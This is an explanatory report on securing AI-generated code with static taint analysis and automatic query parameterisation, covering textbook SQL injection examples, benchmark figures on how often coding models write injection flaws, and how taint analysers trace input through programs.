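# Can static taint analysis and automatic parameterisation secure code written by AI models?

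## What is an injection flaw, and what would a wrapper with no learned parts do about it?

An injection flaw is a place in a program where untrusted input can change the structure of a command that the program sends to an interpreter, such as a database or an operating-system shell. The program assembles the command as text, and part of that text comes from an outside source, such as a form field, a web address or an uploaded file. If that part contains fragments of the interpreter's language, the interpreter runs them. According to Rutgers' *Command injection*, this gives an attacker much the same control as a buffer overflow. The attacker needs only a text box and doesn't have to overwrite memory.

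Injection flaws occur in database queries, in shell commands and in web pages, where they are called cross-site scripting. They are old and well documented, and they still have their own category, A05, in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used list of web application security risks. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* links that category to individual software weaknesses.

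AI models that write code also write injection flaws. One response is to train or prompt the model to do better. Another is to leave the model alone and work on its output. In this report, the generator is the model, whether it runs alone or as an agent. A wrapper is a checker and rewriter with no learned parts that accepts, changes or rejects the code the generator has written. How much security a wrapper can add depends on exactly what it has to detect, as a very small program can show.

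### A query that changes shape

Suppose a generator writes this handler for a web shop, in Python:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
sort = request.args["sort"]
sql = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "' ORDER BY " + sort
cur.execute(sql)
```

The handler reads two fields from the web request, pastes them into a query in SQL (the standard language for databases) and executes the result. If a user enters `Acme` and sorts by the column `placed_on`, the database receives a sensible question:

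```sql
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Acme' ORDER BY placed_on
```

Now an attacker enters `' OR 1=1 --` as the name. The same Python line produces this:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR 1=1 --' ORDER BY placed_on
```

The attacker's apostrophe closes the string literal that the programmer opened (a literal is a value written out in full, such as `'Acme'` or `42`). The database therefore reads a comparison with an empty string, the operator `OR`, and a second comparison, `1=1`. The two hyphens start a comment, so the database ignores the programmer's closing apostrophe and the `ORDER BY` clause. The remaining query is valid and its condition holds for every row, so the handler returns the id of every order in the table.

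Python's documentation shows nearly the same attack under a comment telling programmers never to build queries this way, but many still do. In *Large-Scale Analysis of GitHub and CVEs to Determine Prevalence of SQL Concatenations*, Dennis, Dehaan and colleagues examined 4,762,175 GitHub files, found by searching for calls to popular database libraries. Their classifier found queries built by concatenation in 42% of the Java files, 56% of the C# files and 91% of the PHP files. Concatenation can lead to injection flaws, but it is not a flaw in itself, since the pieces may all come from the program.

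### The criterion for injection

The handler is valid Python. The flaw appears only when the database parses the query, so a test for injection has to refer to the parsed query. Su and Wassermann gave the first formal definition of this kind in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006). They mark the user's characters in the query's parse tree, the branching structure of clauses, expressions and tokens that a parser builds. In a legitimate query, some node of the tree covers the user's characters and nothing else; for `Acme`, that node is the content of the string literal. The attack string has no such node because its characters spread over the end of a literal, an operator, a comparison and a comment.

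Six years later, *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, by Ray and Ligatti, showed that this test misses some attacks and flags some harmless input. If a query ends in `pin=` followed by unquoted input, a user can type `exit()`. The input exactly fills one node, a function call, so the query passes and the database calls the function. Conversely, an application may join a file name and an extension from two fields into one quoted string. Neither input fills a whole node, so the test flags harmless text. Ray and Ligatti instead check whether any of the user's characters fall outside a closed value, meaning a fully evaluated term with no variables. The parse-tree test agrees with theirs on three of their eleven sample queries, though they picked the samples to bring out the differences. Su and Wassermann's tool also lets an administrator choose which kinds of node an input may fill. Allowing only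 literals would stop `exit()`, but the tool would still flag the file name.

A wrapper can combine the two ideas by requiring input meant as a value to stay inside one literal of the parsed query. This criterion is slightly stricter than Ray and Ligatti's rule. In one of their examples, a query tests whether a name is in a list, and an input of an apostrophe, a comma and another apostrophe turns a list of one string into a list of two. They don't consider this an attack, since only values have entered the query. Under the stricter criterion it is a violation, because the input has left its literal. The stricter criterion is more useful here because the standard repair enforces exactly this property.

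The criterion applies to a finished query, but a wrapper has only the program, before any attacker has typed anything. A theorem of Ray and Ligatti mostly solves this problem. They prove, for a simplified version of SQL, that an application is open to attack if it always copies some untrusted input verbatim into its query and at least one input yields a valid query. They prove this by constructing an attack. When the input sits in a string literal, the attack puts three things in front of a harmless value: an apostrophe that closes the literal, the name of a database variable between two plus signs, and an apostrophe that opens a new literal for the value. `Acme` becomes `' + GLOBAL + 'Acme`, and the query still parses. A checker therefore only has to establish that `name` reaches the query unchanged, without searching for a working attack string.

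### How a parameterised query works

The older repair is to escape the input, for instance by doubling every apostrophe so that the database reads it as a character rather than the end of the literal. That would stop the attack on `name`, but whether escaping works depends on where the value appears in the query. Su and Wassermann describe a shop page that doubles the apostrophes in both of its inputs, then compares one of them with `cardtype`, a numeric column whose values carry no quotes. The input `2 OR 1=1` contains no apostrophe to double, so the page lists every stored card number. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* puts escaping last among its four main defences and strongly discourages it.

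Its first choice is the parameterised query. The programmer fixes the structure of the query with a placeholder where the value belongs, and hands over the value separately:

```python
sql = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY " + sort
cur.execute(sql, (name,))
```

The placeholder stands for the complete value, so the query no longer has apostrophes around the name. The protocol that PostgreSQL, a widely used database, provides for such queries shows why this works. A parse step turns the query text into a prepared statement, which may still lack values. A bind step then supplies them, and the database executes the statement. The attacker's string arrives after the parsing is over, so the apostrophe in it can't close a quoted value in the query. The database looks for a customer whose name is literally `' OR 1=1 --` and presumably finds none.

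*PEP 249* (Lemburg, 1999) specifies a common interface for Python's database modules. Its `execute` method takes the query and, optionally, the values to bind. The placeholder can take any of five forms, among them `?`, `:name` and `%s`, so a rewriter has to identify which database module the program uses. The `%s` form also makes safe and unsafe code look almost alike. A comma between the query and the variable `name` binds the variable's value, while Python's `%` operator in the same position inserts the value into the query text before the query reaches the database.

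The repaired line still concatenates `sort`. That field will prove harder, because it names a column and does not supply a value.

### The wrapper as a pipeline

To find flaws like these, a checker needs to know the points where untrusted data enters the program, called sources, and the operations that are dangerous if that data reaches them, called sinks. The handler has two sources, the reads from `request.args`. Its sink is the first argument of `execute`. The second argument is not a sink because values belong there. A sanitiser is an operation that makes untrusted data safe for a particular sink. Converting an input to an integer makes it safe to compare with `cardtype`, but doubling its apostrophes does not, and neither operation can turn `sort` into a safe column name.

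The wrapper first parses the generated program into a syntax tree and rejects code that does not parse. It then uses static taint analysis to trace, without running the program, whether data from a source can reach a sink unsanitised. For each path it finds, it looks for a rewriting rule that fits, such as one that replaces a quoted, concatenated variable with a placeholder and moves the variable into the second argument. Finally, it checks the program again, because a rewrite may leave a second path open or introduce a new mistake.

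If the trace finds no flaws, the wrapper accepts the program unchanged. If it finds flaws and the rules remove all of them, the wrapper passes on the rewritten version. Otherwise it rejects the program and returns it, with the offending path, to the generator or to a person. In the shop handler, the wrapper would bind `name`, check again, and find that `sort` still reaches `execute`. It would then reject the code unless it had a rule for column names.

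The checker's trace can miss a real flaw, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a flaw that isn't there. Recall is the share of real flaws that the checker reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. If a batch of programs contains 100 flaws and the checker issues 90 reports, of which 72 are correct, recall is 72% and precision is 80%. Dennis and colleagues say that static flow analyses failed to catch on as a defence against SQL injection because of false alarms. In a wrapper, a false alarm may also cause sound code to be rewritten or rejected.

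phpMyAdmin exists to run the SQL that its users type for a remote database. Ray and Ligatti still count this as injection, because their definition leaves out the programmer's intentions. A wrapper has no access to those intentions either, so it will refuse such programs unless it has an explicit exception for them.

### What the absence of learning offers

A wrapper with no learned parts gives the same result for the same code every time, unless someone changes its rules. Anyone can read a rule and work out in advance where it will misfire. The wrapper's errors also have different causes from the code generator's. A model reviewing its own code may miss a flaw for the same reason it introduced the flaw, whereas a rule that tracks data from `request.args` to `execute` does not depend on the model's assessment of what is safe.

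None of this makes the verdicts correct. People write the rules, and if their list of sinks omits a library's query function, the wrapper will miss every flaw that runs through that function, in every program. The wrapper also deals only with injection. After the repair, anyone who types `Acme` still sees Acme's orders, whether or not they are authorised to. OWASP warns of this case, in which an attacker swaps one legal value for another that belongs to someone else. A taint rule doesn't report it because the input stays inside its literal and the structure of the query doesn't change.

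### Counting the flaws that remain

Let *p* be the probability that the generator writes a flaw in a given piece of code, *r* the share of those flaws that the checker reports, and *f* the share of the reported flaws that the rewriter correctly removes. The wrapper then removes a fraction *rf* of the flaws, and the probability that one remains is

*p*(1 − *rf*).

With invented values of *p* = 0.30, *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.9, the remaining flaw rate is 0.30 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.084, a little over a quarter of the original. Because *r* and *f* multiply, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. Even a rewriter with *f* = 1 leaves a fifth of the flaws in place if the checker has *r* = 0.8. Cutting the flaws tenfold requires *rf* to reach 0.9, so *r* and *f* must each be about 0.95 if the two are equal.

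An attacker needs only one flaw, so the risk grows with the size of the application. With ten such handlers, and if flaws occurred independently, the chance of at least one flaw would fall from 97% to 58%, which is a real improvement but would still not make the application secure.

The formula counts a flaw as remaining if the checker reports it but the rewriter cannot remove it. A strict wrapper would reject that code instead. In the same example, only the flaws the checker misses, *p*(1 − *r*) = 0.06, would then get through, and the wrapper would reject the programs with the other 0.024 for somebody to fix.

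The formula does not count programs that the wrapper breaks. A wrapper that deleted every database call would remove every SQL injection flaw, but programs that need the database would stop working. More realistically, a rewriter may break a working handler by choosing the wrong placeholder form for the database module, or by binding a string where the old query text contained a number. Any trial of a wrapper therefore also needs a count of the working programs that still work afterwards.

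The value of *r* must also be measured on flaws that this particular generator writes, because recall on a benchmark of planted or human-written flaws may not carry over. A generator that has learned to parameterise the textbook case, `name`, will write its remaining flaws in less familiar places, such as `sort`, where both *r* and *f* may be much lower. As generators improve, *p* and *r* can therefore fall together, and recall measured on an older model may overstate the wrapper's recall on a newer one.

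## How often do AI models write injection flaws today?

The probability *p* that a generator writes a flaw depends on the type of flaw, the task, and how the testers decide that a program is flawed. The best-known early figure comes from Pearce and colleagues, who in 2022 had the assistant GitHub Copilot complete 89 scenarios built around common weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, although according to *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* the prompts often contained partly vulnerable code, which probably inflated the share. Newer tests measure each type of flaw separately, and the rates differ greatly between types.

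### Veracode's tests of single functions

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has run the same test on successive models since 2025. The test, described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), has 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. The prompt does not mention security, and every task has both secure and insecure solutions. The tasks cover SQL injection, cross-site scripting, insecure cryptographic algorithms and log injection, in which an attacker forges a log entry by inserting a line break into text that the program logs. There are five tasks for each combination of language and weakness.

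Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, published in summer 2026, gives an average pass rate of 56% for outputs. The rate is 83% for SQL injection, 15% for cross-site scripting, 12% for log injection and 87% for cryptography, which is unrelated to injection. These four rates average about 49%. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, so the overall figure and the breakdown presumably pool different sets of models. The breakdown is more relevant here, and the mean pass rate for its three injection types is about 37%.

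OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the best score of the eleven models in the summer round, at 68%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) puts GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 next, both at 62%. Six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for the others, while size and specialisation in code made almost no difference. The programming language mattered more, with Python code passing 63% of the time and Java code only 30%. Veracode suspects that the models learned Java from public code that predates modern security frameworks.

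The overall pass rate has hardly changed since the first report in 2025, when it was 55%. Java is the only language with a clear upward trend. The best score is now 68%, compared with the 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 that Veracode recorded in October 2025. The difference between 72% and 68% is about three of the 80 tasks, which is too few to show a real decline.

### What a scanner's verdict measures

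Veracode grades the outputs with its own static analyser, without attacking the finished programs. The results therefore show how often the tool reports a flaw, not how often the code can be exploited. Veracode also has a commercial interest in concluding that AI-written code needs scanning, though that is no reason to dismiss the figures.

Let *r* be the scanner's recall, as before, and let *a* be the share of flawless programs that it flags anyway. The measured failure rate is then

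*pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Two generators can have the same measured failure rate even if one writes nearly twice as many flaws as the other, because scanners differ in how many false alarms they raise. For example, with invented values, a generator with *p* = 0.10 and a scanner with *r* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.09 would produce a failure rate of 17%, the same as Veracode's figure for SQL injection. A generator with *p* = 0.19 and a scanner with the same recall but no false alarms would also produce 17%.

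The problem is probably worse for log injection. Whether a line break in an input can forge a log entry depends on how the application formats its log, which is usually set outside the function the model is completing. A scanner run on the function alone can't check the format, and one tuned to avoid missing flaws will report a flaw anyway. This should distort comparisons between models on the same tasks less than comparisons between flaw types, because the scanner's errors are more likely to affect all models alike.

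In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave seven older tools 81 Python prompts, nine of them designed to draw out SQL injection, and scanned the results with CodeQL, a widely used static analyser. CodeQL found no cases of six of their twelve weakness types, including SQL injection. They then had a language model, GPT-4o, judge those six types. One possible reason CodeQL found nothing is that an isolated snippet may take `name` as an ordinary function parameter, without any web request in the code, so the analyser has no source to trace from.

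A wrapper is a static analyser, so using a static analyser to measure its success would be circular. If both used the same rules, every repaired program would pass, including those with flaws the rules miss. Veracode's rates do, however, indicate how often a checker of this kind would block a generator's code, rightly or wrongly.

### Attacks on the running program

BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, finds flaws by attacking the code instead of scanning it. Each of its 392 tasks requires a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server and uses the database. The testers first check that the backend works, then send it malicious requests that security experts wrote in advance. A request that leaks records or reads a forbidden file proves that a flaw exists, but a backend that withstands every attack may still have flaws that nobody tested for, so the measured rate is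 a lower limit.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports BaxBench runs from October that covered 28 scenarios in three set-ups. Without any security reminder, attacks succeeded against 9 of 26 working backends that came from a direct call to a model, 7 of 23 that an agent built with the Python framework FastAPI, and 6 of 24 that the agent built with another framework, Flask. The total was 22 of 73, or 30%. With a reminder written to match the tests, attacks succeeded against only 9 working backends, but the number of working backends also fell, to 58. These counts cover all the weaknesses in the benchmark, not just injection.

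In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (November 2026) used a successor to BaxBench to test how surrounding code affects *p*. They had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 write 96 backends, then tested these with exploits for seven weakness classes, including SQL injection, operating-system command injection and cross-site scripting. Some repositories already held other applications that were irrelevant to the agent's task. Insecure applications lowered the share of backends that both worked and withstood the attacks by 3.4 percentage points on average, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. With insecure applications present, an ordinary instruction to follow the existing code style doubled GLM 5.3's loss from 4.5 to 9 points.

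This matters for any company that adds an agent to an old codebase. Dennis and colleagues found that concatenated queries are common in existing code, so an agent will often have a bad example in the code it reads. Sun and colleagues also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only on memory errors in C and C++, so those results don't apply to injection.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harsher result for injection. The researchers took 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, removed the code containing each one, and had six agents rewrite it from a specification that never mentions security. For each vulnerability, the agents had three separate tasks, which were to fill in the function, rewrite the whole file, and rebuild the source tree. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and replayed an attack on it. The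 agents wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. Endor Labs, a security vendor, found a similar gap in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, where the top scores in spring 2026 were 84.9% for function and 24% for security.

The six agents together wrote functional and secure code in 23.9% of attempts on the 40 injection vulnerabilities, and no agent did better than 29%. About a third of attempts avoided operating-system command injection, by passing the program's arguments as a list instead of a string that a shell has to parse. But almost none avoided code injection, in which the application runs part of the user's input as code.

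Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. Across all weaknesses, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate rose by 21.5 points to 46.2%, two other agents gained 15 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained about one. More than half of the tasks still failed with the reminder. Because a sentence in the prompt is easier to add than a wrapper, the rates with the reminder are the fairer baseline for judging a wrapper.

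### Whole applications from an empty directory

A test by Tenzai, a company that sells security testing, seems to conflict with these findings. Five commercial coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, each built the same three applications from identical prompts. Tenzai tested the applications with three static analysers and two attacking agents, and a person checked every finding, according to the abstract of its talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026). It found 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, or 69 according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, but none was an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. The blog xhack-net identifies the original account as *Bad Vibes*, by Tenzai's Ori David, and dates the tests to December 2025, so newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

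The agents introduced other kinds of flaws instead. All five wrote code with a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make the server fetch an address the attacker chooses. Four of the five wrote code that accepted orders for a negative quantity. SecurityWeek also reports frequent mistakes in authorisation. DryRun Security, another vendor, had three agents build two applications and scanned each change as it came in. In Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun's chief executive likewise stresses missing security components and faulty authentication logic.

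Tenzai would have benefited commercially from reporting injection flaws, so their absence is more believable. But the sample is small. Even if the 15 applications were independent, finding no flaw in any of them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 18% per application. They were not independent, because they were built from only three sets of requirements.

### Why the rates disagree

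Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Tenzai's and Veracode's results. If each of Tenzai's 15 applications had contained one function that queries the database, and each function had the 17% failure rate from Veracode's tests, the probability that all 15 were clean would be 0.83¹⁵, or about 6%. With three such functions per application, the probability falls to about 0.02%. For cross-site scripting, which had a measured failure rate of 85%, the same calculation gives a probability of practically zero.

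Part of the difference must come from how findings were counted. Veracode counts everything its analyser reports, while Tenzai discarded findings its staff couldn't confirm. Part also comes from the models, since Veracode's averages include weak ones and Tenzai tested leading commercial products.

Task size probably matters as well. An agent that starts from an empty directory picks its own libraries. It can choose a database library that binds values by default and a frontend framework that escapes text before displaying it, and most of its code then can't contain the flaw. A model completing one function has to work with whatever the surrounding code already uses. Wu and colleagues found some support for this. The rate at which their agents wrote code that was both functional and secure stayed level or rose as the task grew from a function to a source tree, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it reached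 nearly a third at the largest size. Wu's team suggests that an agent filling a gap in existing code is more likely to reproduce the vulnerable original.

Task selection can explain the low scores on Wu's benchmark. The 23.9% is a success rate on tasks based on mistakes that developers had made, and the public cases were chosen for fixes that touch many lines and files in large projects. The grader and the size of the tasks cannot explain the scores, because the benchmark uses real attacks and includes large tasks. Some of the agents had also memorised the original projects, and Claude Fable 5 reproduced the published code, including the flaw, more often than any other agent.

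Rates are lower in samples of code that nobody designed as a test. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* covers 2,315 snippets in C, C++ and C# from real conversations between developers and GPT models, and reports 56 confirmed vulnerabilities in 48 files, about 2% of the total. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, with the highest rate in Python. Both figures cover weaknesses of every kind, and they are low partly because many files never touch a database, a shell or a web page.

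A wrapper has to run on all of this code, and the low rate of flaws makes its reports less useful. For example, a checker might flag 80% of flawed programs and 5% of clean ones (both numbers are invented). If 40% of programs are flawed, as in the Copilot study, 91% of its reports are correct. If 2% are flawed, only 25% are. A checker that is precise on a benchmark of tasks likely to produce flaws can therefore give mostly false alarms in everyday use.

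### Where a wrapper has most to correct

Automatic parameterisation was designed to prevent SQL injection, which is also the type of injection flaw that current AI models avoid most reliably. Veracode's figures imply about 38 failures for every 60 injection tasks, of which only 3.4 are SQL injection. A wrapper that fixed every SQL flaw and nothing else would therefore remove 9% of the failures. The test weights each type equally, although the types are not equally common in real applications, but Tenzai's results give no reason to expect a larger share of SQL flaws in new applications. Automatic parameterisation is likelier to be needed in old codebases full of concatenated queries. There may also be a need for protection in parts of a query that cannot take a placeholder, since the 83% pass rate for SQL injection does not distinguish a value like `name` from a column like `sort`.

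Cross-site scripting is the largest item on Veracode's list that could do serious harm, but how often a wrapper would need to catch it depends on how the application produces its pages. The 15% pass rate applies to isolated functions, while Tenzai's agents built whole applications and left no exploitable cross-site scripting flaws. A wrapper would be useful mainly where a generator assembles web pages from strings or turns off a framework's escaping.

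Log injection has the worst score, 12%, but also the weakest evidence, because that figure comes only from a scanner. The fix for log injection, as for cross-site scripting, is encoding rather than placeholders.

The evidence is firmer for command injection and code injection, because Wu's team ran the attacks. On hard cases and without a reminder, agents failed on about two thirds of the command-injection attempts and nearly all of the code-injection attempts. Command injection has a repair that resembles parameterisation, since a list of arguments keeps each value separate much as a placeholder does. Code injection has no such standard form, so a wrapper may often only be able to reject the program.

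## How does static taint analysis trace user input to a query?

Static taint analysis marks data as tainted where it enters a program, carries the mark to every value computed from that data, and reports a flaw if a marked value can reach a sink. Møller and Schwartzbach explain in *Static Program Analysis* that no algorithm can decide exactly how every program will behave, so an analyser has to approximate. It marks a variable as tainted if the variable may hold user-controlled data on some run, and much of its design concerns how often it marks variables that never do.

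The shop handler shows the steps. In this version the wrapper has already bound `name`, and the programmer has added a default column for users who don't choose one:

```python
1  name = request.args["name"]
2  sort = "placed_on"
3  if "sort" in request.args:
4      sort = request.args["sort"]
5  sql = "SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY " + sort
6  cur.execute(sql, (name,))
```

### Tracing taint within one function

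The analyser first turns the function into a control-flow graph. Each line becomes a node, with an edge to every line that can run next. Line 3 has edges to lines 4 and 5 because the program may skip the assignment on line 4. Line 5 can follow either line 3 or line 4.

At each line, every variable is either untainted (U) or tainted (T), with U below T. The join of two values, written ⊔, is the higher of the two, so U ⊔ U = U and anything joined with T is T. For a line *v*, let in(*v*) be the state of all variables just before the line runs and out(*v*) the state just after. The analysis has to solve these equations:

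```
in(v)  = out(w1) ⊔ out(w2) ⊔ ...    over all lines w that can run just before v
out(v) = in(v), with x set to taint(E)    if v is the assignment x = E
out(v) = in(v)                            for any other line
```

Every variable starts as U. A short set of transfer rules gives the taint of an expression:

```
taint("text")           = U
taint(x)                = the value of x in in(v)
taint(request.args[k])  = T
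taint(E1 + E2)          = taint(E1) ⊔ taint(E2)
taint(sanitise(E))      = U
```

Working through the handler from top to bottom gives these states:

| After line | `name` | `sort` | `sql` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | U | U |
| 2 | T | U | U |
| 3 | T | U | U |
| 4 | T | T | U |
| 5 | T | T | T |
| 6 | T | T | T |

The branches meet at line 5. `sort` is still the constant `placed_on` on one path but comes from the user on the other, so the analyser marks it as tainted (U ⊔ T = T). The concatenation passes the taint to `sql`, and the analyser reports line 6 because the first argument of `execute` is tainted. The taint on `name` causes no report because `name` appears only in the second argument.

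One pass is enough here, but a loop may need more. Suppose a program collects several sort columns:

```python
order = "placed_on"
part = ""
for key in ("sort1", "sort2"):
    order = order + part
    part = ", " + request.args[key]
```

On the first pass, `part` is still untainted when the program appends it to `order`, and becomes tainted only on the last line. On the second pass, an edge from that line carries the taint back to the top of the loop, and it spreads to `order`. The third pass carries the taint on `order` back to the top as well, and the fourth changes nothing, so the analyser stops. It always stops, because a value can change from U (untainted) to T (tainted) but never back. With six lines and three variables, the handler allows at most 18 such changes. The analyser starts every value at U because otherwise a variable in a loop could count as tainted at the top merely because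 it was tainted at the bottom, and vice versa, without any source of taint.

Because of the rule for `+`, taint tracking follows more than copied values. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, which describes CodeQL, explains that ordinary data flow follows a value only while it stays the same. Taint tracking adds steps such as `y = x + 1`, where the result depends on the input. By this reasoning the length of a user's name is tainted, even though an attacker can't use a length to inject SQL. Ray and Ligatti's theorem covers input that a program copies verbatim into its query, so a taint report alone doesn't show that the theorem applies.

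Merging also discards the connection between branches. If a program reads `sort` from the request only when `debug` is true, and runs the query only when `debug` is false, no tainted value can reach the database. The merged state records only that `sort` may be tainted, so the analyser raises a false alarm. An analyser that tracks such combinations separately is called path-sensitive. Semgrep, a widely used checker, is not path-sensitive and considers every potential path, even if some can never run, according to its *Dataflow analysis engine overview*.

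### Following calls

Real programs spread the same steps over several functions:

```python
def read(field):
    return request.args[field]

def order_query(column):
    return "SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY " + column

def run(sql):
    cur.execute(sql)

def handler():
    run(order_query(read("sort")))
```

Most analysers compute a summary of each function rather than copy its body into every place that calls it. Copying would make the program grow quickly, and a function that calls itself would never finish expanding. Pyre's *Implementation Details* describes the summaries used by Pysa, a taint analyser for Python. A summary records which sources the function returns, which of its arguments reach a sink, and which arguments pass their taint to the return value. In the program above, `read` returns a source, `order_query` passes taint from `column` to its result, and `run` sends `sql`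 to a sink. Pysa combines the three summaries in `handler` and reports a flaw there.

Summaries can stay small because the transfer rules only join values. A function with *n* parameters has 2ⁿ possible combinations of tainted and untainted arguments, but *n* + 1 bits describe the taint of its result. One bit per parameter records whether that parameter's taint reaches the result, and the last bit records whether the function returns tainted data from a source of its own. Pysa recomputes summaries until a whole round leaves them all unchanged. For example, if `handler` calls `run` and the summary of `run` changes, Pysa analyses `handler` again.

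An analyser may not report a flaw where it should be repaired. In the Python program, Pysa reports the line in `handler` where source and sink meet, but the rewriter would have to change `order_query`, which contains neither, so it needs the path as well as the reported line. In Carlsen-Phelan's *How SonarQube traces a SQL injection your AI coding agent produced*, the commercial analyser SonarQube reports the database call at the end of a twelve-step trace across three Java files. The request parameter passes through a controller and a service before the third file concatenates it into a query. A rewriter may also need several paths, but according to Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, Semgrep shows only one trace per finding, even if taint can reach the sink in other ways. This is another reason for a wrapper to check the program again after a repair.

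### What an analyser keeps apart

An analyser is flow-sensitive if it keeps a separate state for each point in the program. A flow-insensitive one keeps a single state per variable for the whole function, and gets this program wrong:

```python
sort = request.args["sort"]; sort = "placed_on"
cur.execute("SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY " + sort)
```

The constant has replaced the user's value in `sort` by the time the query runs. A flow-insensitive analyser still reports a flaw, because `sort` was tainted at some point.

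Context sensitivity means keeping different calls of one function apart. Let `same` be a function that returns its argument:

```python
label = same(request.args["label"])
cur.execute(same("SELECT id FROM orders"))
```

An analyser without context sensitivity merges the arguments of both calls, so it marks every result of `same` as possibly tainted and raises a false alarm on the second line. A summary avoids this because it records only that the result is as tainted as the argument, and the analyser applies it to each call separately.

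Field sensitivity concerns the parts of an object or a dictionary:

```python
q = {"sql": "SELECT id FROM orders", "note": request.args["note"]}
cur.execute(q["sql"])
```

If the analyser keeps a single taint value for all of `q`, the user's note taints the query. According to Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*, a Pysa model can mark a single dictionary key as tainted. But when a whole object is tainted, so are all its attributes, including `__class__`, which only names the object's type. Semgrep has limited support for tracking taint in separate fields and does not track individual array elements.

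All three programs are safe, so the missing sensitivity reduces precision but not recall. Tracking these distinctions takes time and memory, and analysers differ mainly in how much of each they use.

### Aliases and containers

Two variables that refer to the same object are aliases, and they can make an analyser miss a flaw outright:

```python
parts = ["SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY "]
p = parts
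p.append(request.args["sort"])
cur.execute("".join(parts))
```

Both `p` and `parts` refer to the same list, so appending to `p` changes what the last line executes. The transfer rule for assignments updates only the variable on the left. Even with a rule that lets `append` taint the list it changes, the analyser would mark `p` as tainted but not `parts`. This problem affects lists, dictionaries and other mutable objects, but not Python strings, which can't be changed once they exist. A list is a natural place to collect the optional pieces of a query.

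To solve this, the analyser first works out which objects each variable may refer to, which is called points-to analysis. Livshits and Lam built their taint analysis on this in *Finding Security Vulnerabilities in Java Applications with Static Analysis* (2005). In the example, it would find that `p` and `parts may refer to the same list, so taint appended through one would also be visible through the other. If `p` might refer to either of two lists, the analyser has to taint both, and it can't clear the taint from either when the program overwrites an element through `p`.

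Faster tools skip some of this work. Semgrep has no pointer analysis and may not detect aliasing through arrays or pointers. To run faster, Pysa mostly ignores taint that a function puts into its own parameters, for example by adding a tainted entry to a list it receives. Users can correct individual cases with an annotation. For example, one in Pyre's documentation makes Pysa treat a dictionary as tainted after code calls `update` on it with tainted data.

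### Influence through branches

User input can affect a query without any of its characters entering the text:

```python
if request.args["sort"] == "price":
    sort = "price"
else:
    sort = "placed_on"
```

The user decides which column the database sorts by, but both possible values are constants in the program. This is an implicit flow, since the user's input affects `sort` only through the condition. The equations leave `sort` untainted, which is correct for detecting injection. An analyser that also tracked implicit flows would reject the program, even though choosing between constants is one of the few safe ways to let a user pick a column.

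Ignoring implicit flows leaves a gap. A program could compare each character of the input with every letter of the alphabet and append the matching letter, as a constant, to a new string. The new string would be an exact copy of the input, but the analysis would not mark it as tainted. Few programmers would copy a string this way, though decoding and translation tables can come close. For rules that need to cover conditions, Pysa can treat a conditional test as a sink, and Semgrep's paid version has an experimental option for tracking control.

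A more common difficulty arises when a program checks a value and then uses it:

```python
if sort in ("price", "placed_on"):
    cur.execute("SELECT id FROM orders ORDER BY " + sort)
```

This is as safe as the version with constants, but a plain taint analysis reports it because the string in the query came from the request. The check restricts what the string can be but doesn't change where it came from, which is what taint records. In a similar case in Pyre's documentation, a function displays a string only if the string is in a fixed list, and Pysa raises an issue until somebody declares the function's parameter safe.

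### Where the lists come from

Someone has to specify that `request.args` is a source and `execute` a sink. They usually also have to describe how each library passes taint along, because a library's code is often unavailable or too large to analyse with every program. For example, CodeQL doesn't examine the source code of external packages when it analyses Go, so GitHub's *Modeling data flow in Go libraries* tells users to write a model for any library they want to track data through.

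A model can be a single row of data. GitHub's *Customizing library models for Java and Kotlin* uses this one to make the `execute` method of Java's standard database library a sink:

```
["java.sql", "Statement", True, "execute", "(String)", "", "Argument[0]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

The first five entries identify the method, and `True` extends the row to any class that overrides the method. `Argument[0]` is the position of the sink, and `sql-injection` determines which queries use the row. Models for propagation have the same form. Java's `concat` method needs two rows, one to carry taint from the string it is called on and one to carry taint from its argument. More complicated methods need paths into containers, such as "the elements of this stream".

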